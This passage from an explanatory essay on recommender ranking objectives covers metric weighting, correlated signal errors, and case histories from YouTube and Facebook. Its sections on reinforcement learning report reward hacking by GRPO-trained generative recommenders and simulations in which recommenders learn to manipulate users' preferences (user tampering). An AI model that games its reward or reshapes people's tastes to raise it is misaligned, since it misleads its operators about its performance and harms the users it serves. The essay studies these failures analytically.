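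The network also included a correction for position bias, the tendency to click whatever is near the top of the list. A small side network estimated how much position and device type affected each prediction. The system added this effect to the main prediction during training and left the position out when it ranked videos for users. In a live test, the correction raised an engagement metric by 0.24%.

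The main live tests compared network designs. The engagement metric captured time spent watching recommended videos, and the satisfaction metric came from ratings in user surveys. Zhao and colleagues give the results relative to the smaller ordinary network:

| Network | Multiplications per prediction | Engagement | Survey satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smaller | 3.7 million | baseline | baseline |
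| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Ordinary, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

The gains in the bottom row came partly from a bigger network. The two larger networks differed by 0.35 percentage points in engagement and 1.18 in survey satisfaction. Zhao and colleagues call the improvements significant but publish no confidence intervals. Every network in the table predicted several behaviours, so the test doesn't measure what YouTube gained by ranking on several signals rather than one. It does show that better predictions of engagement and satisfaction can raise watching time and survey ratings together, at least when the starting network is imperfect.

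Multi-task models can also be hard to train. The gates failed in about a fifth of YouTube's training runs, leaving most experts unused, until the team began randomly switching off experts during training. Four years later, *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) addressed a related problem at YouTube, in which the loss grows instead of shrinking and can make the model unusable.

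### Setting the weights

A platform must then decide how much each prediction should count. In the 2019 system, YouTube's engineers combined the predictions by what Zhao and colleagues call "weighted multiplication" and tuned the weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction. Staff at other companies have used a mixture of A/B tests, user surveys and judgement. One rule of thumb from participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe is that the weights that bring users back tend to be higher for actions that take time, effort or intent, such as a long comment, a repost with added text or a bookmark.

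A/B tests can compare a few sets of weights but not many. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of items, so a system that combines nine predictions can keep one weight fixed, but trying every combination of three values for the other eight would still take 6,561 tests. Jannach notes that Netflix has found it hard even to attribute changes in retention to changes in its recommender, partly because retention is already high and partly because the tests need so many users. Tests also can't settle every conflict between metrics. If new weights raise watching time by 0.2% and lower survey ratings by 1%, someone has to decide which matters more.

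Jeunen and colleagues at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, developed a four-step method for learning the weights from data. The company's short-video platforms predicted nine behaviours. The existing weights came from a search for the combination that correlated best with retention, followed by several rounds of manual tuning with online experiments.

1. For three weeks, the company gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights and logged what they did.
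2. It estimated how well any other set of weights would have worked, by averaging the outcomes of these users and counting those whose random weights were close to the candidate most heavily.
3. It subtracted a margin for error from each estimate and chose the candidate with the highest result.
4. It tested the chosen weights against the existing ones in an A/B test.

If user *j* received weights *a*ⱼ and had outcome *r*ⱼ, the estimate for a policy π is

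estimate(π) = Σ [π(*a*ⱼ)/π₀(*a*ⱼ)] × *r*ⱼ / Σ [π(*a*ⱼ)/π₀(*a*ⱼ)]

where π₀(*a*ⱼ) is how likely the randomisation was to produce those weights, and π(*a*ⱼ) is how likely the new policy would be to use them. The third step guards against selecting on noise. Among thousands of candidates, the one with the highest estimate has probably been lucky, and Jeunen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law as the reason for not maximising the raw estimate. Their margin is wider where few users had similar weights.

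Retention turned out to be too noisy to use as the outcome. The logged data could not rule out that the new weights would increase it by 300%, which no change to a ranking could plausibly do. The team therefore maximised a "learnt reward", a metric fitted to past A/B tests so that it would track the company's long-term goal with less noise. Two A/B tests of 14 days gave these 95% confidence intervals for the change:

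| Metric | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The learnt reward rose on both platforms, as the method was designed to achieve. Retention rose detectably only on platform B, where the team had also set different weights for different feeds. On platform A, next-day retention may not have changed at all. Jeunen and colleagues say retention is widely seen as a strong indicator of satisfaction, but they report no survey, so the tests don't show whether users were happier. Automating the search makes it easier to find weights that serve a given goal, but people still have to choose the goal. They also have to choose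 it for YouTube's later Learned Ranking Function, which replaces fixed weights with a trained model.

### Choosing weights by faithfulness, noise and ease of gaming

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) proposes a principled way to choose weights before running any tests, by judging each behaviour on three properties. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the behaviour is on an item the user values, on reflection, than on one they value less. Noisiness is how much predictions of the behaviour would vary if the model had learned from a different sample of data. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for creators to increase the behaviour artificially. For example, likes are more value-faithful than clicks, because people click on both good and bad items, but likes are rarer and so may be harder to predict.

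In their model, two creators each offer one item to one user, and the platform should rank the more valuable item first. For behaviour *k*, let *F*ₖ be the expected gap between the predictions for the better and the worse item, and let σₖ² be the variance of the prediction error. If the errors are independent, the weights *a*ₖ most likely to put the better item first are proportional to

*a*ₖ = *F*ₖ / σₖ²

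Suppose predicted survey answers have a gap of 2 and an error variance of 4, while predicted clicks have a gap of 1 and an error variance of 1. The best weight on surveys is then 0.5 and the best weight on clicks is 1, although surveys are twice as faithful. The chance of the right order under different weights follows from their formula:

| Weights (surveys, clicks) | Chance that the better item ranks first |
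|---|---|
| Surveys only | 76% |
| Clicks only | 76% |
| In proportion to faithfulness (2, 1) | 80% |
| Best weights (0.5, 1) | 84% |

This is an argument for keeping some weight on an imperfect behavioural signal if it is easy to predict. It also means the best weights change over time, because as a platform collects more survey answers, its survey predictions become less noisy and should count for more.

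In the model, how easy the score is to game makes no difference to the user. Both creators face the same costs and gain the same amount from an extra point of score, so in equilibrium they put equal effort into gaming, which cancels out and leaves the ranking unchanged. Only the creators lose, because they waste that effort, so they are better off when the heavily weighted behaviours are hard to manipulate.

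The result depends on assumptions that often fail. If the creator with the worse item can use tricks more easily, the effects of the creators' tricks don't cancel out. The model also holds each item's value fixed, so a trick never makes an item worse to watch. In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, tricks do make items worse, and gaming can wipe out everything users would have gained. It would be unwise for a real platform to ignore how easily a signal can be gamed just because gaming doesn't harm users in this model.

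Milli and colleagues tested their formula on data about roughly 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They took the links with at least 100,000 views in each month of 2017 and ranked them by six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger. As an illustration, they counted a "love" as worth 1 to the user and every other reaction as worth its correlation with "love". They estimated the weights from one month and used them to rank the next month's links. They compared these weights with ones based on faithfulness alone and with those Facebook reportedly used at the time, which counted every reaction other than a like as five likes.

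The weights that allowed for noise favoured "love" and "wow", and produced more total value than either alternative. Their top-ranked links also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from higher-quality websites, although the formula used neither measure. These improvements make the result more persuasive than the gain in value alone would, because Milli and colleagues had defined value by the same kind of reactions that they used for ranking. But no user saw these rankings, which were the same for everyone, and the exercise could not capture how publishers would respond once "wow" became valuable. Milli and colleagues suggest that platforms could measure value with surveys instead of reactions.

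### Signals that share their errors

Milli and colleagues assume in their formula that errors in different signals are independent, but on real platforms they often aren't. An exaggerated headline can raise clicks, comments and shares at once, so averaging the three will still push the article up the ranking.

The noisy-selection model shows the size of this problem. Expected value per unit of score is again 1 / (1 + error variance), but the score is now the average of *n* signals. If each signal's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

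error variance of the average = (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The last column of the table gives the expected value of the top-scoring item among 1,000.

| Signals | Error variance | Value per unit of score | Value of the top item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| Four, independent errors | 0.25 | 0.80 | 2.9 |
| Four, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Five, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
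| Any number, errors correlated at 0.5 | above 0.5 | below 0.67 | below 2.7 |
| Four correlated at 0.5, plus one independent | 0.385 | 0.72 | 2.8 |

Four signals with independent errors raise the value per unit of score from 0.5 to 0.8. If the errors correlate at 0.5, four signals raise it only to about 0.62, and a fifth of the same kind adds almost nothing. Even an unlimited number of these correlated signals would do no better than two signals with independent errors. Adding one signal of a different kind to the original four raises the figure to 0.72 if it gets two and a half times the weight of each of the others. With equal weights, the increase is smaller.

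If a feed already uses clicks, likes, replies and shares, adding another reaction button probably helps less than adding a signal whose errors have different causes, such as a survey answer a day later. Two signals with different names may both come from the same impulsive moment, and a survey that appears straight after a gripping video may share some of its errors with watch time.

### A product that returns can't catch

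Returns seem to be a different kind of signal because they come after the purchase and take the buyer some effort. But that effort also makes them less reliable, since buyers may keep products they dislike. Suppose the shop adds product C, which 6% of viewers buy. Forty per cent of the buyers dislike it, but only 2% send it back because returning it is hard, perhaps because it is bulky or the seller charges for collection. Assume for simplicity that buyers of A and B return exactly the purchases they dislike.

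| Product | Buy | Return | Dislike | Score at *w* = 2 | Value per view if a disliked purchase counts as −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 30% | 30% | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| C | 6% | 2% | 40% | 0.058 | 0.012 |

C ranks first but is worth the least. Raising the weight on returns, *w*, increases C's lead over B, which is 0.01 + 0.0013*w*. A limit of 100 returns per 10,000 views wouldn't help, because C produces only 12 and could still be shown in every view. A better model wouldn't help either, since the predictions of purchases and returns are already exact. The score has no term for buyers who dislike a product but keep it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes applies to a combined score as much as to a single metric.

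Sellers could also learn from C. If A's seller made returns so awkward that only 5% of buyers sent the product back, A's score at *w* = 2 would rise from 0.024 to 0.054 and A would overtake B. The product would be no better, and its unhappy buyers would be worse off. A shop that ranks by returns therefore has a reason to set the returns policy itself, so that return rates are comparable across sellers.

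The more direct remedy is to ask buyers whether they are glad they bought the product. With answers from 100 buyers of C, the shop would know the share who disliked it to within about 10 percentage points. That would put C's value between roughly zero and 0.024 per view, well below B's 0.045. The estimate assumes that the buyers who answer are typical of those who don't, and a product with only a dozen sales can't provide 100 answers.

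## Simulations and offline tests with reinforcement learning

In the invented shop, people choose the ranking formula and the software only supplies predictions. A reinforcement learning system instead changes its own recommendations to raise the reward. It can therefore engage in "reward hacking" in the original sense of the term, by exploiting errors in the reward that nobody knew about.

### Training a recommender on a reward

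The reward for showing an item might be 1 if the user clicks it and 0 otherwise. Designers can count only this immediate reward, or also the rewards from later recommendations.

Several companies now use reinforcement learning to train generative recommenders. These borrow their design from language models. Each product has a short code, often of three tokens that run from broad type to fine detail, and the model writes out the code of the product it recommends. It first learns from past behaviour to predict each user's next item. A second stage then often uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

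1. The model generates a group of candidates for one user, typically a few dozen.
2. A reward model gives each candidate a score, *r*.
3. The training program compares each score with the rest of the group: advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, then repeats the process with other users.

Suppose the reward is the predicted chance of a click, and four candidates score 2%, 4%, 4% and 10%. The mean is 5% and the standard deviation is 3%, so the last candidate has an advantage of 1.67. If its true chance of a click is only 3%, training still pushes the model towards it and towards products with similar codes. Small errors can matter as much as large ones. If the scores are 4.9%, 5%, 5% and 5.1%, the top candidate has an advantage of 1.41, though the difference may be pure noise.

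The reward often comes from the ranking model that the company already uses. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. No program can check a recommendation, and users react only to the few items they see. A ranking model can score any candidate, but it learned from records of those limited reactions. Its scores are therefore least reliable for new and rarely shown products, which a generator can propose.

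### A personal score that produces the same list for everyone

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, studied one such reward, which came from a collaborative-filtering model. This kind of model predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar histories. They froze the model and used its scores to train a small language model on two Amazon datasets, Beauty (15,750 test users and 7,819 products) and Sports (19,679 test users and 10,052 products).

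Li and colleagues counted how many different products the recommender ranked first across all test users. They also measured the hit rate, the share of users whose actual next product appeared in the recommender's top ten. The table gives averages over three training runs for the version that used multi-token codes.

| Reward used in training | Beauty: different products ranked first | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: different products ranked first | Sports: hit rate |
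|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Rule: match the user's actual next product | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |
| Collaborative-filtering score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Each product's average score only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Score minus the product's average | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| The same, divided by the product's spread of scores | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

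Training on the collaborative-filtering score made the recommendations much more alike. The random reward had almost no effect, so the training procedure alone does not explain this collapse in variety. The rule-based reward didn't cause a collapse either, but that comparison is less controlled because it used a higher learning rate.

When the frozen scorer ranked the catalogue itself, it put 3,407 different products first across users on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports. Its hit rate on Beauty was 6.95%, compared with 1.30% when every user got the same list, ranked by average score. The scorer therefore held useful information about individual users that the trained recommender did not learn.

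Li and colleagues split each score into the product's average across users and each user's difference from it. Suppose a popular shampoo averages 5 and a little-known sunscreen averages 2, and one user's scores for them are 5.5 and 4. The raw scores favour the shampoo, but subtracting the averages leaves 0.5 and 2, which favours the sunscreen. Training on the averages alone produced the most extreme collapse, and training on the differences alone produced more variety than training on the raw scores. This is probably because the averages push the model the same way for every user, while the differences push it in different directions. The experiments show that the averages contribute to the collapse, but not how much of it they cause.

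A penalty for moving too far from the starting model, a standard safeguard against reward hacking, made little difference. Increasing the penalty tenfold changed the number of products ranked first by no more than about 23.

It is less clear whether the collapse harmed users. Li and colleagues tested two kinds of product code on each dataset, and the overall hit rate fell by a statistically significant amount in only one of the four combinations. But among users whose next product was of middling popularity, the hit rate fell in all four, by 9% to 56%. An average over all users may not show this loss to people with less common tastes. The correction can also lower the hit rate, because some products have high averages for good reason. With multi-token codes on Beauty, subtracting the average lowered the hit rate from 8.43% to 8.13%, a statistically significant drop.

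All the tests were offline, and none measured satisfaction. A hit means only that the recommender listed the item that came next in the user's record. Li and colleagues report similar trouble in two earlier projects. MiniOneRec lost accuracy with a collaborative reward, and its developers suspected reward hacking. In ReRe, the reward rose while accuracy fell.

### JD.com: using the reward only where it seems reliable

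Xu and colleagues tried to use an unreliable reward selectively at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. The reward was a production ranking model's click prediction. To test it, they compared the recommender's ordering of 50 candidates with the ranking model's ordering of the same candidates. The product the user chose next had an average position of 15.8 in the recommender's order and 15.3 in the ranking model's, so the reward added almost nothing overall.

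The ranking model seemed to help more on difficult cases, where the recommender had placed the right product outside its top third. In these cases, it improved the product's average position from 30.1 to 18.7. Some of this gain comes from how the cases were selected, since even a random order would put the right product at about 25. The remaining gain suggests that the ranking model captured information that the recommender missed.

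Their method, AdaGRPO, always trains the recommender to predict the user's actual next product. It adds the GRPO reward only for examples that pass two checks:

- The recommender finds the example difficult, meaning that at least 16 of its 50 candidates seem more likely to it than the right product.
- The ranking model can tell good from bad, meaning that it places the right product in its top 16 and puts five products generated for other users below 45th place.

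Xu and colleagues trained on about 175,000 user histories from one week and tested on the following two weeks. The table shows the results at the end of training. An invalid code is one that matches no real product.

| Training | Hit rate in top ten | Invalid codes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| Reward only | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| Reward and next-product prediction in a fixed mixture | 11.06% | 0.59% |
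| AdaGRPO | 11.63% | 0.27% |

The second row is a clear case of reward hacking. The average predicted click score of the top ten rose from 0.198 to 0.216, but the recommender got worse at finding what users chose and produced eleven times as many invalid codes. The fixed mixture prevented the fall in the hit rate, but most of the rise in invalid codes remained.

AdaGRPO's advantage over the fixed mixture is harder to judge. Xu and colleagues also divide the test examples into five equal-sized groups by difficulty. Averaged over these groups, the hit rate is 10.66% for the mixture and 10.71% for AdaGRPO, a gap of 0.05 percentage points. The gap between the overall hit rates is 0.57 points, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

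The method has also been tested only on a small scale. When the team gave standard GRPO more training data, the hit rate dropped sharply as the recommender exploited faults in the reward model. They write that a robust remedy is still under development and leave larger-scale training of AdaGRPO as an open problem.

### Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu: rewards with several parts

Other companies combine several signals in the reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OneMall*, describe a shopping recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Its reward is a weighted sum of three predictions from the live ranking model:

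reward = predicted click + 30 × predicted click and purchase + predicted revenue

The weight of 30 compensates for the rarity of purchases. For the starting model's top ten, the three terms come to about 0.078, 0.073 and 0.098, so none dominates. However, all three come from one ranking model and may share its errors. That model also sorts the candidates later in the pipeline, so it is unlikely to demote products that the recommender found by exploiting the ranking model's errors.

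GRPO raised the average reward of OneMall's top ten from 0.249 to 0.261. This test cannot detect reward hacking, because the reported score uses the same formula as training, so a system that exploited errors in the ranking model would also score higher. However, Zhang and colleagues did see a warning sign when they gave the reward too much weight, because the recommender predicted product codes less accurately and produced fewer valid ones.

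*RedMall* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network with a shopping service. The recommender's reward includes clicks, which the paper calls real-world feedback. A recommended product earns one point for each of the three parts of its code that matches the code of a product the user clicked soon afterwards. The system adds the predicted chances of a click and of a purchase, each with a weight of 1. These chances are usually far below 1, so a single matching part can outweigh both.

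Logged clicks are harder to exploit than predictions because they record what people did. But they cover only items that an earlier system showed, so a better product that nobody saw earns no points. The matching rule may also have a loophole, because it gives a point for matching the third part of a product's code alone, even though the meaning of that part depends on the first two. Two unrelated products could share the third part by coincidence.

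The companies' live tests compared their new systems with the ones already in use:

| System | Offline effect of reinforcement learning | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGRPO | Hit rate in top ten: 11.01% to 11.63% | Product page views +0.43%, click-through rate +0.27%, time spent +0.23% |
| OneMall | Reward model's score for top ten: +4.6% | Sales value +14.7% for product listings, +10.3% for short videos, +4.9% for live streams |
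| RedMall | Hit rate in top 50: 19.48% to 19.97% | Shopping: sales value +1.08%, daily buyers +0.95%. Advertising: click-through rate +0.59%, value to advertisers +2.24% |

Much of the live gain may come from changes other than reinforcement learning. OneMall and RedMall also had new product codes and model designs, and neither company reports a live test of the reward alone. In RedMall's offline tests, the other changes together raised the hit rate by 5.3 percentage points, and reinforcement learning added 0.5.

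JD.com tested the fixed mixture live from 1 to 15 March and AdaGRPO from 24 to 31 March. The mixture produced no significant change in page views, click-through rate or time spent, whereas AdaGRPO's gains were significant. Xu and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly, because the tests ran in different weeks against different control systems.

None of these studies measured user satisfaction, and they report no surveys, ratings or returns. The RedMall shopping test lasted seven days, which is too short to see whether buyers kept what they bought.

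### Systems that change the user

In all the studies so far, the reward concerned one recommendation or one list. A system that also counts later rewards can raise its total in another way, by changing users to make them easier to please. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it would choose differently in a world where its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

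In one simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. The five simulated users range from strongly left to strongly right. The strongly left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing a post from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

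This makes it worthwhile to show people posts they dislike. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing post multiplies the left-wing user's chance of clicking left-wing posts by 1.1. Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would bring about 18. A system that maximized only the chance of the next click would never show the right-wing posts.

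Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each choice. It learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed partisan users posts from the opposing side, and in the second half it mostly showed them posts from their own side. It did the same with simulated users that were not used in training. The centrist user's preferences did not respond in this way, and the recommender showed posts that matched them.

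A much simpler system earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training led to the manipulative policy even though a gentler one did about as well. The similar rewards also mean that banning such tactics might reduce rewards only slightly in this simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose no penalty of their own, and they argue that existing remedies for systems that tamper with their reward function don't carry over, because here the system changes the user, not the reward function.

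Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do propose a penalty. Their simulated users have tastes that drift towards whatever they expect the feed to offer. Some tastes also make a user's choices more predictable, and so easier to satisfy. The recommender is rewarded for the value each chosen item has for the user at that moment. Carroll and colleagues add two further terms with equal weight:

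- the value the item would have had under the user's original tastes
- the value it would have had under their "natural" tastes, meaning those they would have developed with a feed that picked items at random

The table shows totals over a session, averaged over 1,000 simulated sessions, for systems trained directly on the simulated users.

| System | Value under current tastes | Under original tastes | Under natural tastes |
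|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Considers the whole session | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Considers the whole session, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-sighted system did best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create, but its choices were worth nothing by the user's original tastes. The penalty largely corrected this, but it reduced value under current tastes by about 30%. It also discourages welcome changes, such as a listener coming to love opera through recommendations. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will sometimes penalise harmless systems, and they do not want a feed that keeps people's tastes fixed.

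Real platforms can't observe users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The penalty still worked when they used this model for training. The model overestimated the unpenalised long-sighted system's combined score on the three measures, at 8.9 instead of the true 6.3, but its estimate for the penalised system was still higher.

### What simulated users can show

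One objection to these simulations is that their designers built in the effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users to become polarised when shown opposing posts. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may lack this property. Neither study can therefore estimate how often real recommenders change people's preferences, or by how much.

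The simulations support the claim that if recommendations can change users in ways that increase later rewards, and the system learns from long-run rewards, it can discover a manipulative strategy that no engineer intended. The first condition has some support from outside the simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarisation rule on research with social media users, and Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to displayed content affected people's mood, beliefs and preferences. This research is evidence that content influences people, but it does not show that a recommender has learned to exploit that influence.

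The shopping systems from JD.com, Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu don't clearly meet the second condition. Their rewards come from predicted or logged responses to individual recommendations, so the model isn't rewarded for making a user easier to please next month. Some risk remains even without this direct incentive. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the system that considered only the next choice also shifted users' tastes, though less strongly.

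Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much recommender systems manipulate people's preferences in practice. Measuring this would take a long field experiment that randomly assigned people to a system trained on either immediate or long-run rewards. Researchers would need to ask both groups about their interests and opinions outside the feed, before the experiment and again months later, because they can't tell from clicks alone whether a system has learned what people like or changed it.

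## Case reports from YouTube, Facebook and X

Simulated users respond as their designers programmed them to. The longest records of how real users and creators respond to ranking systems come from YouTube, Facebook and X. All three have revised their ranking after finding problems with it. Outsiders know about these revisions mostly from company announcements, former employees, leaked documents and published code.

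### YouTube: from clicks to watch time to surveys

In its early years YouTube favoured videos that people clicked on. Viewers click before seeing the video, so they are responding to the title and thumbnail. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, gave an example in the company's 2021 blog post *On YouTube's recommendation system*. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a thumbnail that advertises footage and gets a person in a bedroom talking about the match, but a system that counts clicks still records this as a success.

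Viewers learn to distrust such thumbnails, but only up to a point. Tom Cunningham, the economist who led the 2024 workshop paper on non-engagement signals, explains why in a separate note on engagement ranking. Honest publishers can choose only from true headlines, while dishonest publishers can choose from any, so the most clickable headlines are false more often than average. Readers become more sceptical of exciting headlines, but some of these are true, so people keep clicking and dishonest publishers stay in business.

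In 2012 YouTube switched to maximising watch time. An invented example shows what this fixed and what it didn't. Suppose YouTube shows each of three thumbnails to 1,000 people:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 120 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Honest thumbnail, short answer | 80 | 3 | 240 |
| Honest thumbnail, same answer padded out | 80 | 7 | 560 |

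The misleading video ranks first by clicks and last by watch time. But the padded video ranks above the short one by watch time, although both give the viewer the same answer.

Goodrow wrote that views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube made the change. Cunningham also reports a short-term fall in clicks, followed by a long-term rise in retention. Clicks would fall if many of the old ones had gone to clickbait, but also if the new system favoured longer videos, since people watch fewer of those in an evening. The immediate drop is easy to attribute to the change, but the later rise in retention is harder to attribute without a published holdout, and neither Goodrow nor Cunningham says how large it was.

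By 2016, YouTube's engineers had found a problem with watch time too. Jim McFadden, who worked on recommendations, worried that too many people felt they had wasted the hours they spent each night on sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials. He also noticed that nothing in YouTube's data recorded how much he had liked the videos he thought particularly good, including a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace.

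YouTube responded with a survey, which had been influencing recommendations for ten months when Reuters described it in November 2017. The company was asking nearly 10% of its users about videos they had enjoyed. One version asked people to rate a video from the past week on a five-point scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". The system used the answers to predict which videos other people would rate among the best they had watched recently. YouTube also put less emphasis on thumbs up and thumbs down, because people press those buttons for different reasons.

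The survey gave YouTube a new signal for ranking, but according to Reuters the company's chief aim was still to maximise viewing time, which gives it more advertising slots to sell. Recommendations accounted for 70% of watch time by then, up from 40% in early 2014. That share shows how much the ranking mattered to the business, but it does not measure whether people were glad they had watched.

YouTube's executives acknowledged that the survey could help misinformation spread. If a viewer rates a video calling the moon landing a hoax among the best of the week, the system will recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow said he would love the satisfaction signal to push such videos down, but that people report satisfaction with "quite a variety of things". In Cunningham's experience with other survey questions, people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time",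 and most such answers correlate highly with engagement.

Whether this is reward hacking depends on what YouTube wanted. If it wanted only satisfied viewers, the hoax video succeeded, and the survey measured their satisfaction correctly. If YouTube also wanted viewers not to be misled, then satisfaction was a proxy that left out accuracy. Surveying more people would not fix this, because viewers who believe the hoax can't report that it misled them.

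YouTube has tried to deal with accuracy separately. In 2017 it was giving well-known news organisations more prominence in searches on trending topics, and it planned something similar for science videos. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those claiming that the earth is flat. It said that by the end of that year Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube itself decided what counted as borderline and did not release data that would let outsiders check the figure.

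### Facebook: "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would show more from friends and family and less from businesses and publishers. He said the change would be good for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Facebook called the new objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

Documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager, point to a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually use Facebook less, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (Wall Street Journal, September 2021). The two motives are compatible. Cunningham points out that a comment makes the platform more valuable to the person who receives it, so a company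 has reason to encourage comments even if they don't benefit the people who write them.

Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

It then adjusted the points based on the people's relationship, so an exchange between close friends counted more than one between strangers.

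Publishers noticed the effects within months. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official about a post on things white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn thousands of comments and shares. He complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or see their work underperform, while posts about subjects such as self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Facebook's researchers reported that political parties were adapting too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted the party's posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

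*Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus in the Washington Post in October 2021, traces the history of the points Facebook gave to emoji reactions. Facebook cut all the reactions to four points in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook cut the reactions to one and a half points in 2020, and that September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent material, and that their activity did not change.

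The last result matters because if cutting a reaction's weight to zero doesn't reduce activity, the weight was not justified even commercially. But anger was only part of the problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that, per 1,000 views, a holiday photograph gets 80 likes and 5 significant comments, while a political post gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions, 12 significant comments and 10 plain reshares.

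| | Original points | With anger at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 80 + 150 = 230 | 230 |
| Political post | 20 + 100 + 360 + 50 = 530 | 430 |

The political post still ranks well above the photograph, because most of its points come from comments. With anger worth zero and the other point values unchanged, the photograph would rank first only if a comment were worth less than about 1.4 points.

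MSI combined more signals than many ranking objectives, but nearly all its signals measured how strongly people reacted. An argument raises comments, reshares and emoji together, so the signals shared their errors. A comment earned the same points whether it congratulated someone or insulted them. Publishers could also see which of their posts did well and make more like them without knowing the formula.

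The objective was also hard to correct because Facebook used it to judge its own work. In 2020 staff proposed removing a boost for posts predicted to set off long chains of reshares and comments. They had already removed it for political and health content, and tests suggested that this reduced the spread of false material. According to an internal note quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was willing to test the change more widely but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. By August 2021 Facebook was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts.

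Cunningham also writes that in 2020 the company told the feed's engineers to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to refer only to what users preferred, because it was nervous about seeming to take sides. Engineers could still lower the weight on a reaction, but they could less easily argue that a post should rank lower because it was bad.

Facebook told the Journal that any optimisation will be exploited in some ways. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said this was why the company had an integrity team to find and limit such problems. A company statement also denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, saying that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames MSI for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower finding by Facebook's own staff that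 the objective rewarded posts they considered harmful.

#### What Facebook measured

Facebook reportedly found in internal measurements that the new objective had little effect on how people felt. In a 2018 holdout test, 0.5% more people were at the highest level of satisfaction under that objective. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being.

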